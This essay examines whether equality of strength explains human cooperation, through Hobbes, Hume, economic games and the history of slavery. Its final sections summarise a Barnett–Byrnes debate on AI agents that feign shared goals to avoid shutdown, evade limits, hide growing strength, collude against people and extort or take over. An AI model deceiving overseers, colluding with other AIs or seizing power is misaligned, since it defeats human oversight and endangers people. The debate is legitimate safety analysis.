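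Hobbes used kings as an example of equals with nobody above them, who keep forts and guns on their frontiers and spy on their neighbours. His remedy for ordinary people was a power strong enough to keep everyone in awe, which means the government and its subjects are no longer equals. A modern state could crush any individual citizen, but its officials are individually no stronger than anyone else and need one another's help to rob the public on a large scale. Whether they give that help is again Byrnes's question of who guards the guards.

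He also asked readers who thought him too gloomy to consider their own habits. They arm themselves for a journey, lock their doors at night, and lock their chests even against their own children and servants. These habits show that people expect some theft, but they are weak evidence of how many people would steal, because one thief in a town of a thousand is reason enough to buy a lock.

### People who cannot resist

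Rough equality of strength can't be the whole explanation, because people also care for those who are powerless. They sit with dying relatives who can neither reward them nor retaliate, whereas a ruthless consequentialist would stop visiting once the will was signed, unless somebody who mattered was watching. Parents get up several times a night for a baby who will remember none of it. Grandparents, neighbours and the police may protect a baby from harm, but that protection doesn't explain why a parent sings to it.

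Strangers can be almost as powerless. In the dictator game, the recipient must accept whatever the other player gives. In the *ultimatum game*, the recipient can refuse the offer, and then neither player gets anything. Suppose a player has 10 euros to divide and expects the recipient to refuse anything below 3. A ruthless consequentialist will offer 3 in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game. Since people do give money away in dictator games, the recipient's power to retaliate cannot explain all of their generosity. The owners of the lost wallets were similarly powerless, because they did not know who had their money.

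Hume could explain these cases by what he called humanity, a concern for other people's happiness that expects nothing in return. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac (2015) interprets him as saying that people can feel this concern for someone far away, long dead or invented for a play, even if that person doesn't know they exist. But she argues that people act on it mostly for the few who are close to them, so it doesn't reliably protect everyone else. For example, the bookkeeper may be sorry to read about a flood abroad and still send no money.

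Philosophers disagree about which people, if any, are as helpless as Hume's creatures. According to Zagorac, Martha Nussbaum objects that Hume's test for justice would exclude women, animals, and people with physical or mental disabilities. Simon Hope replies that human beings depend on one another too much to be so unequal, and that Hume's word "species" restricts the case to other kinds of creature. Hope's point about dependence strengthens the equality explanation, because even a powerful man needs other people's work and company. But dependence is a weak protection when the stronger party can force the weaker one to work, as a slave owner does with the enslaved people he depends on.

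People with a little power may sometimes be worse off than people with none. In Byrnes's theory, sympathy turns into its opposite when someone starts to look like an enemy. A toddler who screams and kicks doesn't usually look like one, but a tenant who withholds a month's rent may, and the landlord who would have felt sorry for her may now enjoy evicting her. She has lost some of the protection of his sympathy without gaining enough strength to bargain with him. The theory leaves open how often this happens.

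### Conquest, slavery and reform

Hume wrote that Europeans' superiority had tempted them to think of American Indians as on the level of animals, and had made them throw off every restraint of justice "and even of humanity". This supports the equality explanation, since people behaved much worse where they expected little effective resistance, but it weakens his hope that humanity would protect those whom justice did not. Approval Reward would have given the conquerors little reason to stop, because the people they admired were mostly other Europeans.

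Hume gave the treatment of women as another example. He said that in many nations women could not own property, and that men acting together had the physical strength to keep things that way. But he thought women could usually break up this alliance through charm and persuasion. Men's loyalties are divided, since each man has a mother and perhaps a wife or daughters, and a man who cares about them is an unreliable member of an alliance against women. Hume was too optimistic about the results, because for more than a century after he wrote, English law gave husbands control of most of their wives' property.

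A despot is usually no stronger than his guards. He has power because they obey him, and they obey partly because each expects the others to. Hobbes's premise of rough equality still applies to him personally, as the several coup attempts worldwide each year suggest. It helps his subjects much less. They may outnumber his soldiers a hundred to one, but they have to find a way to act together, while the soldiers already have officers, weapons and orders. Groups can therefore differ greatly in power even when their members are about equally strong.

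Unequal power can also make scheming easier at work. In a forum discussion about AI, Byrnes described a former acquaintance whom he considered a high-functioning sociopath. The man had gained a professorship by taking too much credit for a project, and later became head of research at a major American university. According to Byrnes, he sought out students with precarious visas because they could not quit, and he said so aloud. Nobody can check this account, but it describes what a schemer would do if equality were the main obstacle. He would avoid students who could leave, because they would have nearly as much bargaining power as he did.

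The strong have also given up advantages. In 1833 the British Parliament passed an act to abolish slavery in most of the empire, although enslaved people could not vote in parliamentary elections. All-male parliaments later gave women the vote. Equality of strength cannot easily explain these decisions by itself, but it may have contributed, since rebellions had made slavery more dangerous to maintain and women had organised to demand the vote.

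Cofnas offers two explanations for the wider spread of liberal values: large numbers of people gain from them, and richer, more advanced societies suppress violence better and make it easier for people to empathise with one another. If self-interest was the main cause, reform should have followed shifts in power, whereas if empathy was, some reforms should have come while the beneficiaries were still weak. Empathy seems to better explain why British voters who had never met an enslaved person supported abolition, but a planter who feared a revolt may have accepted it out of self-interest.

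### Could law and trade restrain AIs of similar strength?

Equality of strength became a central issue in a debate about AI in December 2024. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett (2024) argued that the first AI agents able to make long-term plans would probably not be much more capable than people. Some would have goals of their own, but none could take over the world. As long as people could modify or shut them down at will, these agents would have a strong reason to pretend to share human goals. Barnett suggested that people consider granting them some legal rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, while keeping controls on them.

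Barnett's example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it is about as capable as a person, stealing paperclips is a bad plan, because someone may catch it and switch it off. If it can earn money and buy paperclips, it will usually get more of them by working within the law. He granted that this would not restrain an AI whose goal was theft itself, but thought that few possible goals were like that.

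Byrnes replied that this was like ending burglary by handing the burglars the money. He argued that whatever limits people set, an AI that wants something beyond them will look for a sneaky way around them. An AI that wants paperclips can make more of them if it can own property, and it might make even more if it can also start a pandemic without getting caught. He accepted that the AI might find no good plan in a particular case, but said that a capable agent without friendly motives would keep searching.

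Barnett thought people rarely search for such plans because the plans rarely work. Societies change their rules and customs when cheating starts to pay off, and if they did not, people would copy successful cheats until cheating became normal. He noted that many students began using ChatGPT to write their schoolwork once it worked, whether or not they thought it was wrong, and he expected schools to respond with measures such as supervised work. On this view, respect for property and contracts is mostly a cultural invention that people adopted because it helped them cooperate, and rational AIs in a similar situation would have reason to adopt it too.

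Byrnes answered that Barnett could not know how rarely antisocial plans would work unless he had spent months looking for ways to profit from them, as he had spent months learning about AI or economics. Byrnes said that he never considered theft or fraud, but he suspected that he or Barnett could find opportunities with a negligible risk of discovery if they tried seriously. Some frauds run for a year before anybody notices them, which suggests that he is right about some jobs. The failure of antisocial plans does not easily explain why most people never look for such opportunities, because these people have never examined whether the plans would work.

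Another participant gave historical examples in support of Barnett. After Europe's wars of religion, guarantees of religious liberty let people with opposed beliefs live together. Democracy gives the losers of an election a peaceful way to regain power. Drug cartels cannot ask a court to protect their property, so they more readily use violence to protect it. Byrnes agreed that two ruthless agents can cooperate if the incentives are right, but each has to make sure the other never stands behind them with a knife. He did not think peaceful human societies worked that way, because most people want to fit in.

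Both accepted that agents of similar strength could be held to a bargain under some conditions. They disagreed about how closely people would have to watch such agents, and about what would happen once the agents were no longer of similar strength.

### When one side keeps getting stronger

Barnett supported his case with the political scientist James Fearon's (1995) argument that war destroys things both sides want, so there should usually be a settlement both prefer to fighting. Rational opponents fight because their bargaining breaks down, not just because their values differ.

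Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. The stronger would win a war 70% of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a war and the weaker 30 − 10 = 20, so both do better with any settlement that gives the stronger between 60 and 80. Now suppose the stronger country would win 99% of the time and lose only 1 by fighting, while the weaker would still lose 10. The stronger can expect 99 − 1 = 98 from a war, so it will accept no less in a settlement. The weaker can expect 1 − 10 = −9. Both still prefer some settlements to war, but the weaker country would get at most 2 from them.

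Byrnes made this objection more starkly. If an AI could profit from a pandemic, the negotiated solution would be for people to pay it not to start one, and another AI could make the same threat five minutes later. Very capable AIs might also agree among themselves to take everything people owned, which would make them the larger coalition in the villagers' terms. As the AIs stood to lose less from a war, they would have less reason to offer people anything, until the only settlement left was a painless death for those who did not resist.

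A shift in the balance of strength causes trouble even before one side becomes hopelessly weak. Suppose the two countries are equally strong today, but both know that one will soon win 99% of wars. The other can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting now and at most 2 from a settlement later. The rising country can promise to accept half, but nothing will make it keep that promise once it is stronger. The declining country therefore has the reason to strike first that Hobbes described, and the rising country has a reason to hide its strength.

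Barnett expected people to remain safe for a different reason. He argued that as AIs take over the economy, people will find it harder to resist them, but AIs will also have less to gain by harming people. He compared people in that future to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never stand in the way of anyone else's goals. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's governments, others might have reason to oppose them, but they have no such power, so nobody needs to.

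The comparison leaves out what hunter-gatherers may own. A weak group can pose no threat and still live on land that a stronger group wants, as many American Indians did. Barnett addressed a similar objection about wild animals, which people kill in large numbers by clearing forests. He gave three reasons to expect AIs to treat humans better than people treat wild animals. Humans, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements. AIs might protect less capable agents because they expect newer AIs to surpass them, much as adults support norms that protect the elderly. And humans might enhance their own abilities enough to keep up.

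The first reason would not have protected Hume's creatures, who were rational and presumably able to talk and make promises, but could not punish anyone who broke a promise to them. The second works only if future AIs care how their predecessors behaved, or can enforce the norm against one another. Byrnes thought "norm" was a misleading word for agents that do not want to follow norms for their own sake. Such agents would obey only rules that someone could enforce. The second reason also cannot fully explain human kindness, since adults are kind to babies without expecting to become babies themselves. The third would restore rough equality if people could manage it in time.

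Barnett thought that even if AIs practised some extortion, they would create so much wealth that people could still end up better off than if AIs had never existed, perhaps with a comfortable retirement. That depends on the AIs leaving people a share that the AIs could take at little risk. The philosopher Brian Barry, whom Zagorac also cites, had raised the same problem about an encounter with a technologically advanced species. By Hume's test, that species would owe people no justice, and people would have to rely on its humanity. Much stronger beings can be gentle without fearing retaliation, as parents are with infants, but Byrnes expects AIs to lack the motives behind such care unless they copy them from people or somebody builds them in.
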